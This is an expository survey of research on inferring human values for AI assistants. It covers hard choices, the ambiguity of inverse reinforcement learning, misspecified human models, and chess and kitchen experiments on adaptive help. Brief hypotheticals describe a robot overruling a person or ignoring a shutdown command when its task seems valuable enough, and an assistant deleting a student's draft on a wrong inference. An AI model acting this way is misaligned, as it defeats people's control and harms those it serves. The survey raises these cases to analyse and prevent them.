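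Engineers have two standard ways to handle several objectives, and Wang argues that neither can identify a hard choice. One is to take a weighted sum of the objectives, which always produces a ranking. The other is to list the *Pareto-optimal* options, meaning those for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. The choice between two options on this list could be hard, an exact tie or easy. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on it, because the cake is better in one respect, yet the choice between them is easy.

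Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) concludes from this that there are no correct weights for an AI system to discover. A list of Pareto-optimal options only postpones the problem, since the system must eventually act, and choosing an option requires weights, an arbitrary pick or a human decision. The argument depends on Berlin's premise, which Spizzirri adopts without proving it. People also have to act without correct weights, so the argument counts more against systems that claim to have found the right answer than against systems that help people reach an answer.

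### What forced choices look like to an assistant

An assistant that doesn't allow for incommensurable options may mistake a person's choices between them for errors. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who must choose between options she can't compare will look irrational, because she may choose differently each time. They suggest she might combine two utility functions, with a weight that nobody else can see.

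Suppose joining up scores 10 for country and 0 for family, while staying scores 0 for country and 10 for family. If the student's weight on country is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 each time he considers the question, he picks each option half the time. Raising the country score for joining from 10 to 11 raises his chance of joining only to 52%. To an assistant with a Boltzmann model, he looks like someone with a low $\beta$ who can barely tell good options from bad. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to defer to someone with a low $\beta$, so it may overrule the student on a question where he has made no mistake.

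Offering people an option that is worse in every respect can distinguish the two explanations. The student never picks an option that is worse for both his country and his family, whatever weight he uses, but someone with a low $\beta$ picks it almost half the time if the difference is small. The kidney study can't distinguish the explanations, because two patients with balanced advantages would also be close together on a single scale, where a Boltzmann model predicts that errors are most common. RLHF data are even less help, according to Benavoli and colleagues, because raters usually have to choose one answer and can't say that the two are incomparable.

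Benavoli and colleagues also argue that some values should take absolute priority. On an ordinary scale, enough of a small good outweighs any large one, which mathematicians call the *Archimedean property*. A robot that reasons this way might ignore a shutdown command if its task were valuable enough. They propose a *lexicographic* ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The robot compares options first by whether they obey the command, and considers the task only to break ties.

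### Values that explain other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that human values are more predictable than all this suggests, because people want many things for the sake of other things. Miriam gets a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu. If having the flu is worth −100 to her, and she believes the shot cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, the shot is worth 6 to her even if she gets nothing else out of it. An assistant that knows these links can infer values that a person has never expressed. For example, it can work out that a person who values her health wouldn't want a scorpion in her bedroom, without having seen anyone run from one.

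This partly supports the case for a fixed function. If Miriam learns that the shot doesn't work, she will stop wanting it, but she will still want to avoid the flu just as much. Some apparent changes in values are therefore only changes in beliefs. But the account doesn't help with Sartre's student, who may care about his mother and his country for their own sakes, so that neither value explains the other. De Font-Reaulx assumes that a single number can represent how much someone values each outcome. He also leaves open what an assistant should do when a desire rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke because they think it is harmless.

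### Can a larger model restore the fixed function?

Researchers who infer goals can answer that a fixed reward can handle changing tastes if the state records them. The reward would give the woman 5 for reading when the state records that she has a reader's tastes, and 1 when it records that she has a clip-watcher's. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have decided how to score a whole course of events, they can always build an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward that has the same best policies, provided that its state includes the full history.

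Designers have too many fixed functions to choose from. The one just described scores clips above reading, by 11 to 10. Another gives 5 for reading and 3 for clips whatever her current tastes are, and it scores reading above clips, by 10 to 6. Both work with the same enlarged state, so that state gives designers no reason to prefer either.

The assistant could treat this choice as one more unknown and ask her how she would like her tastes to develop, which would work if her answer were stable. Bob's answer changes. Before his conversion he never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, and afterwards he always wants to see them. The answer the assistant gets depends on when it asks, and its own actions can change that answer. The limits on learning that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved apply here.

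A similar answer for values without a common scale is that an assistant can be uncertain between several reward functions. Spizzirri objects that uncertainty about which function a person has differs from uncertainty about whether they have one. In the student's case, an assistant that gives even odds to a function that favors country and one that favors family would score joining up at 5.5 after the small improvement, and staying at 5. It would therefore recommend the army, although the student doesn't rank joining above staying.

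An assistant could instead keep both functions, without assigning them probabilities, and treat one option as better only when both functions rank it higher. It would then recognise the student's choice as a hard one. Wang describes a study of liver allocation that took a similar approach. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, identified those that were worse than some alternative on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. This is sensible when someone has time to decide. But the rule requires unanimity, as ParetoUD does, so the assistant again has no basis for acting on its own when the functions rank the options differently.

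Even if the assistant leaves the decision to the student, it may influence him. Wang argues that people often resolve hard choices by deliberating, forming a preference they didn't have before. If the student talks the decision over with the assistant, it helps form that preference. Nobody can judge from his earlier values whether the assistant led him to the right preference, because those values favoured neither option.

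## Can values be told apart from mistakes?

User-optimal advice helps only if the assistant can identify which of a person's choices are mistakes. The nervous driver may avoid the left turn because she dislikes it or because she panics. Researchers disagree about how well an assistant could tell these reasons apart by watching her drive.

### One behaviour, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's skills, biases and habits. An assistant sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

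Suppose a man can have cake or fruit after every meal and always takes the cake. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is rational | Picks the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Bring cake |
| He is perfectly anti-rational | Picks the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Hide the cake |
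| He is a creature of habit | Takes cake whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | None needed |

All three predict cake at every meal, so watching him eat more meals can't separate them. The habit planner ignores the reward, so it fits whether he loves cake or loathes it. Armstrong and Mindermann use this argument alone to prove their first theorem, that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. They add that whatever the assistant does next, it can't rule out a reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

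Even when people are rational, inverse reinforcement learning can't fully determine their rewards from their behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no decision. Watching people in different environments can reduce the rest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough, a learned reward will carry over to new ones. But this requires knowing the planner, which is how a person turns rewards into behaviour. An unknown planner could turn the same reward into different behaviour in each environment, so variety alone doesn't help.

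### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces what a woman would do in every situation is a million bits long. Any planner and reward that fit her reproduce the same behaviour when combined, so together they can't be much shorter than a million bits.

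The three explanations from the cake example come very close to that minimum. The habit explanation is the million-bit program plus a short instruction to ignore the reward. The rational one instead adds to the program an instruction to give 1 point for whatever the program does and 0 for anything else, and the anti-rational one is the rational one with two signs reversed. Reversing two signs also turns any sensible account of her into its opposite, in which she wants everything she really hates and her actions tend to work against those wants. The two accounts are almost equally long, so an assistant can't use simplicity to decide which one to believe.

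Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part is a conjecture. The rest of the argument depends on a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account was shortest, but they would already have to know it.

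### Normative assumptions

People read each other's motives every day and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

If designers assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, they can rule out that the cake eater is anti-rational, but not that he is a creature of habit. Suppose he asks his wife to stop buying cake. Designers who assume that a considered request reflects his values better than reaching for cake does will conclude that eating the cake is a mistake. Without that assumption, the request is just more behaviour, and it could be the mistake instead.

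The designers could similarly assume that the driver chooses well at the fork, where she is calm, and less well when she faces oncoming cars. If she keeps choosing the avenue and then failing to turn, panic is the better explanation, because a driver who disliked the turn would have taken the back streets. If she takes the back streets, the app still can't tell whether she dislikes the turn or expects to panic.

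Information about how someone reaches a decision can also help tell values from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a hand that loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She calls his bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confident play that he has the winning pair. These opposite rewards lead to the same call. Nobody can yet tell from a human brain whether Alice estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but if she were a program, a reader could check her code, provided that the variable names mean what they seem to mean.

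### How much error a human model can tolerate

Designers who accept some normative assumptions can build a human model, but it will never be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors the standard models tolerate. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. If the assistant instead assumes Boltzmann rationality, it will still identify the best actions as long as the person's most likely action in every state is the best one, whatever pattern her other errors follow. This condition fails if the driver panics, because her most likely action at the junction is then the wrong one.

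A wrong value of $\beta$ alone does not change the inferred ranking of policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why for a closely related model, in which behaviour depends only on the product of the reward and the randomness parameter, so an error in the parameter rescales the whole reward. The driver's inferred dislike did change with $\beta$, from about 25 minutes to 15, but only because the app had fixed the value of a minute beforehand.

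Suppose her true $\beta$ is 0.1, and the app also sees her choose between two easy routes that differ by 5 minutes. She takes the faster one 62% of the time. An app that wrongly assumes $\beta = 1$ but can adjust the penalties for time and for the turn will infer 0.1 for each minute and 2.5 for the turn, so the turn is still equivalent to 25 minutes.

Errors about how much someone cares about the future are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct assumed discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. In 2023, they had presumed that it would.

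Suppose an hour of practice at the junction causes the driver 92 points of stress and brings a benefit worth 100 points a week later. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, practice is worth −92 + 0.9 × 100 = −2 to her, so she usually skips it. An assistant that assumes a factor of 0.95 needs a reward that also makes practice worth −2. It can keep the benefit at 100 and raise the stress to 97, since −97 + 0.95 × 100 = −2. It will then advise her not to practise. With the true stress of 92 and a factor of 0.95, practice would be worth +3. If she would want her choices judged with a factor of 0.95, she skips practice because she is short-sighted, but the assistant concludes that she dislikes it more than she does.

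This error equals the gap between the discount factors multiplied by the later reward, here 0.05 × 100 = 5 points. A gap of 0.001 would produce the same error if the later reward were 5,000. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so no gap is small enough to be safe in every case.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards that rank all policies the same way are at distance 0, and rewards that rank them in reverse are at distance 1. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart, which means they are roughly unrelated. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the assistant is not guaranteed to learn a reward closer than 0.5 to the true one.

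The same holds for any error about how actions lead to outcomes. In one of their examples, a person walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands her straight to the right or on either of the two diagonals, each with probability 1/3. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any move to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which averages to (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. She would behave the same way on the slippery grid under either reward, so an observer couldn't tell from her behaviour there which one she has. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, a step to the right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

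Small errors in recording behaviour can also matter. With $\beta = 1$, a person picks an option that is better by 0.01 points 50.25% of the time, and one that is worse by 0.01 points 49.75% of the time. An assistant would need tens of thousands of choices to tell the two cases apart. Confusing them is harmless if the person hardly cares which option she gets, but a very erratic person could produce the same percentages even when a great deal is at stake. Skalse and Abate prove that every human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness.

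### Options the person never considered

An assistant can also be wrong about which options a person had in mind. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't noticed the cheaper ones in a plain packet beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both packets concludes that she likes flashy packaging. Suppose it starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer the flashy packet by 2 points or the plain one by 2 points. With $\beta = 1$, her purchase raises the probability that she prefers the flashy one to 88%. It should have stayed at 50%, because the flashy packet was the only one she had noticed.

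Freedman and colleagues used simulated gridworlds to test several kinds of mismatch between the options a person chooses from and the options a robot assumes she has. The median loss was zero for each kind. The effects of some mismatches cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from either set. Losses were largest when the person's set lacked the best option and the person and robot each considered options that the other did not. In the worst case, a robot can take the person's choice as strong evidence for the opposite of her true reward.

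### The case that better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) begin *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* with a warning similar to Skalse and Abate's. They consider tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial to any setting between 0 and 1. They prove that, for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still have a true reward very far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards.

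Their proof constructs this person to fit the data. Suppose the assistant has seen her turn the dial to 1 and infers that she likes high settings. She actually likes low ones, but she is also oddly drawn to a tiny range of settings right next to 1. Her single most likely setting is in that range, but the range is so narrow that she would almost always choose a setting outside it. Hong and colleagues argue that such people, and such unrepresentative data, are unlikely in practice.

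Their main result is a reassuring one. They measure the error in a human model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the person's actions really were than the model predicted. If the driver turns left 25% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.13. If the model predicts 30%, it is 0.006. With $\theta^*$ as the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ as the inferred ones, they prove that

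$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the person's real policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, and the average on the right covers the states she actually visits. If $c = 0.1$, improving the prediction from 50% to 30% lowers the limit on the squared error from 2.6 to 0.12.

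The constant $c$ comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*. The logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, must curve downwards everywhere by at least an amount set by $c$. The curve can then have only one peak, so once an action starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. Many ordinary choices behave this way. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found an exception in a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

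The bound can be very loose. For a person who discounts the future differently from the model, Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence itself:

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|.$$

With $|A| = 5$ actions, a largest reward $R_{\max}$ of 3, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.98, the formula gives 900. Even a divergence of 14 means that the model gave the person's actual choices odds of about one in a million. The formula guarantees that the error will vanish as the discount factors converge, but it is little help in estimating the error when they are any realistic distance apart.

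The experiments give a better idea of how large the error in the inferred reward is likely to be. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could cross dangerous ground to a distant goal or stop at a nearer square worth 1, and the assistant had to infer what the goal was worth. The person either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In both cases, small differences between the person and the assistant's model of them produced small errors in the inferred reward.

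The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft and the assistant has to infer where the landing pad is. Simulated players misjudged the engine's power or were still learning the game. Ten real people also played, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate these people, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards that network. The inferred location became more accurate as the model became more human-like. The researchers could check this because they had placed the pad. But the same network generated the behaviour and served as the target for the model, so the test didn't show how to find a good human model.

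### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Skalse and Abate ask whether an assistant is safe for every reward a person could have, so one bad case makes the answer no. Hong and colleagues bound the average error over possible datasets, and they restrict which rewards and people they consider.

This result depends mostly on strong log-concavity, which rules out pairs of different rewards that produce identical behaviour. The theorem about discount factors relies on such pairs. For example, at a discount factor of 0.95, practice is worth −2 whether it has a stress of 97 and a benefit of 100, or a stress of 2 and no benefit. Under strong log-concavity, a reward halfway between the two would have to make every action more likely than either does, and the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

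The experiments avoided the problem in the same way, by giving the assistant only one unknown number to estimate. If the driver's app knew the benefit of practice and had to infer only the stress, its estimate could still be wrong by 5 points, but it couldn't confuse high stress offset by a benefit with low stress and no benefit. Skalse and Abate noted that their negative results might not hold if designers could restrict the possible rewards. But the true reward must be among those that remain, which behaviour alone can't confirm.

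The two teams also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters, but Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be small even when two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the left turn are almost equal, but the first encourages turning and the second discourages it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a small error in the reward may cause a large loss in a new environment. Their results therefore give designers good reason to improve human models, but don't guarantee that acting on an inferred reward will be safe.

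### What biases can reveal

Chan and colleagues measured what happens when the assistant has the right model of a bias and when it has the wrong one. An ideal planner can find the value of each state by repeating the *Bellman update*:

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

Value iteration starts with any guess $V_0$ of each state's value. To update a state, it adds each action's immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, averages over the possible outcomes, and keeps the highest result among the actions. After enough repetitions, the values settle. Changing one part of the update produces a particular bias.

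| Part of the update | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Average that favours better actions | Boltzmann rationality |
| Probabilities $P$ | Raise each to a power above 1 and rescale | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities $P$ | Shift towards good outcomes | Optimism |
| Reward $r$ | Give losses more weight than gains | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Put weight on the larger of the two | Judging an experience by its best moment |
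| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Lower it | Short-sightedness |

For example, a person under the illusion of control might square the probabilities of each outcome and rescale them to sum to 1. If an action succeeds 70% of the time, she plans as if it succeeds about 84% of the time, since 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84.

The researchers generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried a reward set at one of four levels, which made 64 possible combinations. The assistant watched up to 30 steps of a simulated person's behaviour and calculated the probability of each combination. Its score was the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true combination, so lower is better. Giving all 64 combinations equal probability scores 4.16, and giving the true one a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9.

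Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could give a worse score than inferring nothing and keeping the initial beliefs. In a separate gridworld, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward because the large one was too far away for her to consider. An AI that modeled her as Boltzmann-rational would infer that the two rewards were nearly equal.

When the assistant had the correct model, every bias except loss aversion could make the person easier to understand than a perfectly rational one. Biases could help because they sometimes made behaviour depend more on the reward. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much she valued speed, so the assistant's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 from guessing evenly among the four possible rewards. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the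 road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Her choice lowered the log loss to 0.690, about what the assistant would score if it had narrowed the four possible rewards to two.

An assistant that knew the type of bias but misjudged how strong it was often still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This fits the more hopeful results of Hong and colleagues. The tests again used a short list of possible rewards that included the true one.

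Every person in these tests was simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, experimenters can't score an assistant on real people without knowing what those people really want. Experimenters could ask them or infer it from their behaviour, but both methods rely on assumptions about the biases being studied.

### Learning the biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what can go wrong when designers assume the wrong bias. A student allows a month for a paper she expects to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An assistant that blames a preference for immediate rewards may infer that she enjoys writing late at night. It might then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again. Designers might avoid assuming a bias by having the assistant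 learn both the reward and how the person plans.

Shah and colleagues represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This assumption doesn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found, since the network could still learn to model a person as always minimising the opposite reward, so they tried two further assumptions.

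One version assumed that the person was close to optimal. It trained the planner and the rewards together while keeping the planner near optimal behaviour. The other version included some tasks where the person's reward was already known. The assistant learned the planner from those tasks, held it fixed, and then searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in the remaining tasks.

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better still, even when the assistant knew some of the rewards, because the neural network planned much less accurately than an exact calculation. These results date from 2019 and depend partly on the network, so learning might do better with a more accurate one, though it would still need one of the extra assumptions.

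More recent work relaxes other parts of the standard model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers biases in what people pay attention to, which could matter when a driver doesn't notice a gap in the traffic. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines another source of ambiguity, the agent's beliefs about the world. The driver might go straight on because she thinks left turns are illegal there. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling suboptimal people assumed a fixed policy, and studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning.

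*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers a guarantee for people who are slightly wrong about their own objective. If a reward close to the true one explains their behaviour, an assistant that optimises the learned reward will do about as well in new environments as they would, apart from error due to limited data. The assistant won't add much to their mistakes, but it has no way to correct them.

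The most practical way to separate the driver's values from her mistakes is to watch her do a task whose reward is known. Laidlaw and colleagues knew the reward when they built human models for AssistanceZero, because they had told each participant which house to build. An instructor could similarly ask the driver to reach the clinic as fast as she safely can, on a practice run where only time counts. If she now makes the turn every time, she probably avoids it on ordinary trips because she dislikes it. If she still goes straight three times in four, panic is the more likely reason. The app could then use what it learned about her planner on everyday trips, provided she drives the same way when nobody is testing her.

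## Does adapting to mistakes improve people's results?

Researchers who test assistants on people mostly use games and quizzes, where everyone is trying to win or to answer correctly, so a poor choice is clearly a mistake. These tests can show whether people do better with an assistant that allows for their mistakes than with one that simply recommends the best action. A fair comparison would give both assistants the same people, tasks and number of chances to help, but few studies come close to this.

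### A model of how chess players continue

Narayanan and colleagues trained their model of human play on 256 million positions from games on the website Lichess. They started from an existing neural network for chess and added players' ratings, which measure playing strength, as an input, so that one model could imitate anyone rated between 400 and 2800. A player rated 800 is close to a beginner, and few people reach 2400. For any position, the model estimates how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each move, and what result to expect if players of that strength finish the game.

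With these estimates, an assistant can follow the rule for a single intervention and pick the move that gives the best result if the player then continues alone. The researchers call this strategy Valuemax. They compared it with Stockfish, a very strong chess engine that assumes perfect play will follow.

The first comparison was a simulation that used 100,000 random positions from real games at each of five ratings. The researchers tried three moves in each position: the player's own, Stockfish's and Valuemax's. After each move, the human model played both sides to the end of the game 64 times. Valuemax had the highest win rate at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish was more than 2 percentage points at a rating of 800 and about 0.3 points at 2400. Strong players can follow up most of the engine's moves, so they gain little from easier ones.

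This test favours Valuemax because Valuemax chose its moves using the same model that simulated the games. If the model is wrong about how people play, the simulation repeats the error when it scores the result.

The researchers also simulated whole games in which the assistant replaced a move whenever the expected gain exceeded a threshold, so a lower threshold meant more replacements. For players rated 800, Valuemax beat Stockfish even when the assistant replaced up to half of their moves. For players rated 2400, Valuemax was ahead only when the assistant replaced up to about 5% of their moves, or two in a 40-move game. At higher rates Stockfish did better, because Valuemax assumes that players continue without further help, which was no longer true.

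### The trial with 20 players

Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 people through local chess clubs. Seven were rated from 800 to 1600, six from 1600 to 2000 and seven from 2000 to 2400. Each played 30 fast games against the human model, starting from prepared positions. Ten games began just after a human move, ten after Stockfish's move and ten after Valuemax's. From then on the participants had no help.

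The researchers selected 100 positions, 20 for each of five ratings, where their model predicted that Valuemax would beat both Stockfish and typical human play by at least 20 points. Testing on ordinary positions would have required far too many games. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points takes about 10,000 games for each method, and this trial had 200.

Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after Valuemax's move than after either of the others. In the weakest group, Valuemax led Stockfish by more than 35 points, well above the model's prediction. Players rated above 2000 did equally well after Valuemax's and Stockfish's moves, although the model had predicted a large gap there too.

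The way the researchers chose positions may explain part of the failure in the top group. They looked for large predicted gains, which also turns up positions where the model wrongly favours Valuemax. These errors should make up a larger share of the positions chosen at 2400, where the average gain is only 0.3 points, than at 800. Narayanan and colleagues also note that strong players are especially hard to model. With about 70 games per method in the top group, the trial could easily have missed a true lead of ten points.

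The trial also gave participants no choice about following the advice. They saw only the position after the recommended move had been played for them. The results are good evidence that weaker players do better from positions that suit their ability, but the trial didn't test whether those players would accept a suggestion that leads to such a position or prefer Stockfish's.

### Removing the worst options

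An assistant can also remove poor choices and let the person decide among the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which the player tries to save as much as possible of a burning forest, shown as a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the other fires may spread to neighbouring tiles, more easily where the trees are dense.

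The researchers trained a neural network to play the game by itself. In each state $s$, it gives every action a score, which the system rescales so that the worst action gets 0 and the best gets 1. The player may choose the best action, or any action $a$ whose rescaled score $\tilde q(s,a)$ satisfies

$$\tilde q(s,a) + W \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ determines how much freedom the player has, and $W$ is a small random boost. Suppose four tiles are burning, with scores of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0. Without the boost, the player can choose between the first two tiles if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and among the first three if $\varepsilon = 0.2$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the player can choose only the tile the network scores highest, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ any of the four.

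The boost makes people's average results change smoothly as $\varepsilon$ changes, so designers can search for the best value without trying them all. The researchers' search procedure divides the range into intervals and tests the midpoint of each. It drops intervals that do clearly worse than the best one, halves the rest and repeats.

In the experiment, 1,600 people recruited online played ten games each, at various settings of $\varepsilon$. They did best with $\varepsilon$ at around 0.1, when their reward was 29.65% higher than without help and 2.31% higher than the network's when it played alone. Since the reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, people lost about 30% fewer tiles with the system than without it. Person and AI together did better than either alone, which is called complementarity, and people didn't have to judge when the AI was right.

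However, most of the improvement came from the network. The two percentages imply that the network alone lost about 28% fewer tiles than unaided people did. The people's contribution was the remaining 2.31%, which is at most about two tiles per game on a board of 100. The researchers also seem to have picked the best setting from the same games they used to measure it, which tends to make a result look slightly better than it is.

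The system adapts to people only through $\varepsilon$, which depends on their results but has the same value for every player and state. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that varying it by state might work better. The network scores each action as if it will play the rest of the game itself, so the scores don't reflect what a person is likely to do next. The study had no group who saw the network's highest-scoring action and were free to ignore it, so we don't know whether the restriction was necessary.

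### Tips based on optimal play

*Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) takes a rival approach to Valuemax. Its assistant estimates the value of each action as if optimal play will follow, an assumption Valuemax was designed to avoid. But the assistant uses records of human play to choose which mistake to talk about.

The method scores simple rules of the form "in this situation, do that". For each rule, it replaces people's actions in the recorded games with the rule's action wherever the rule applies, then adds up the resulting values of $Q^{*}$. The rule with the highest total becomes the tip.

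The example of the nervous driver shows how this can work despite the wrong assumption. Suppose again that she tosses a coin at the fork and makes the left turn one time in four. The tip "take the avenue" changes her choice half the time, and each change appears to save 5 minutes, so it scores 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The tip "turn left at the junction" applies to the half of her trips when she takes the avenue, and on three-quarters of those it turns a 20-minute drive into a 6-minute one, so it scores 0.5 × 0.75 × 14 = 5.25. The method picks the junction tip, which would really save her 5.25 minutes on average if she could follow it. If the junction tip were not on the list, the method would tell her to take the avenue, which would make her trips 2.75 minutes longer on average.

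The researchers tested their tips in a virtual kitchen. The player assigns chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and tries to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible. In one version, the kitchen is fully staffed for three rounds. In the other, the chef leaves after two rounds and the player plays four more without one. The researchers first collected data from 355 players who had no tips, then ran the main experiment with 1,317 people in the first version and 1,011 in the second. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group had no tip for the situation under test, and the others saw the tips below.

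| Source of the tip | Full kitchen | Kitchen without a chef |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues' method | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
| Most popular choice of earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |
| Frequent actions in optimal play | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

In the full kitchen, 35% of people who saw the method's tip played the last round perfectly, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. Without the chef, 19% of people who saw the method's tip did so, compared with less than 1% in the other groups. People without a tip needed all four rounds to reach the level that people with the method's tip reached in their first round.

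The tip about the server is hard to believe, because the server takes 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef takes 8. But if the sous-chef cooked all four burgers, the cooking alone would take 32 steps, and the best possible plan finishes all the work in 34. Players could ignore the tip, and many did at first. More than twice as many followed it in the last round as in the first round after the chef left.

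Advice taken from optimal play doesn't always help people, though. In the best plan, the sous-chef plates twice, but people who saw that tip did worse than people who saw none. The tip concerns the end of the game and doesn't help with the cooking, which slows everyone down. The researchers think players couldn't fit the tip into the rest of their plan.

Getting more people to follow the tip about the server barely improved their results. In a follow-up with 1,496 people, the researchers paid some participants to follow it during the first two rounds without the chef. In the last round, after the payments had stopped, this group's compliance was 18 percentage points higher than that of the group that had only seen the tip, but they finished only 0.4 steps sooner on average. When the researchers combined payment with a message that successful players had followed the tip, compliance rose by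 13 percentage points and performance hardly changed.

Bastani and colleagues did not test a tip chosen based on how people would actually continue playing, so their results don't show whether such a tip would have done better. They do show that advice based on optimal play can help a great deal if it addresses a serious mistake and people have several rounds to work out what else to change. The chess players, by contrast, had only one game from each position, and nobody explained the move to them.

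### Choosing when to help

Some systems adapt the timing of help and leave its content alone. In Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, the help is another model's prediction, and a policy decides which cases to show it for. The policy estimates the value of showing it in case $x$ as

$$\text{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x),$$

where $r_0$ is the chance that a person will get the case wrong without help, and $r_1$ is the chance with help. If people misjudge 30% of similar cases alone and 20% with the prediction, the value is 0.1. The policy shows the prediction where this value is highest, up to a fixed budget, and never where it is negative.

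Help can make people less accurate. In earlier data on telling fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, people were right about 79% of the time without help and 76% when they always saw a prediction. A system that offers help whenever a case is hard doesn't account for this, since the help may be bad in those same cases.

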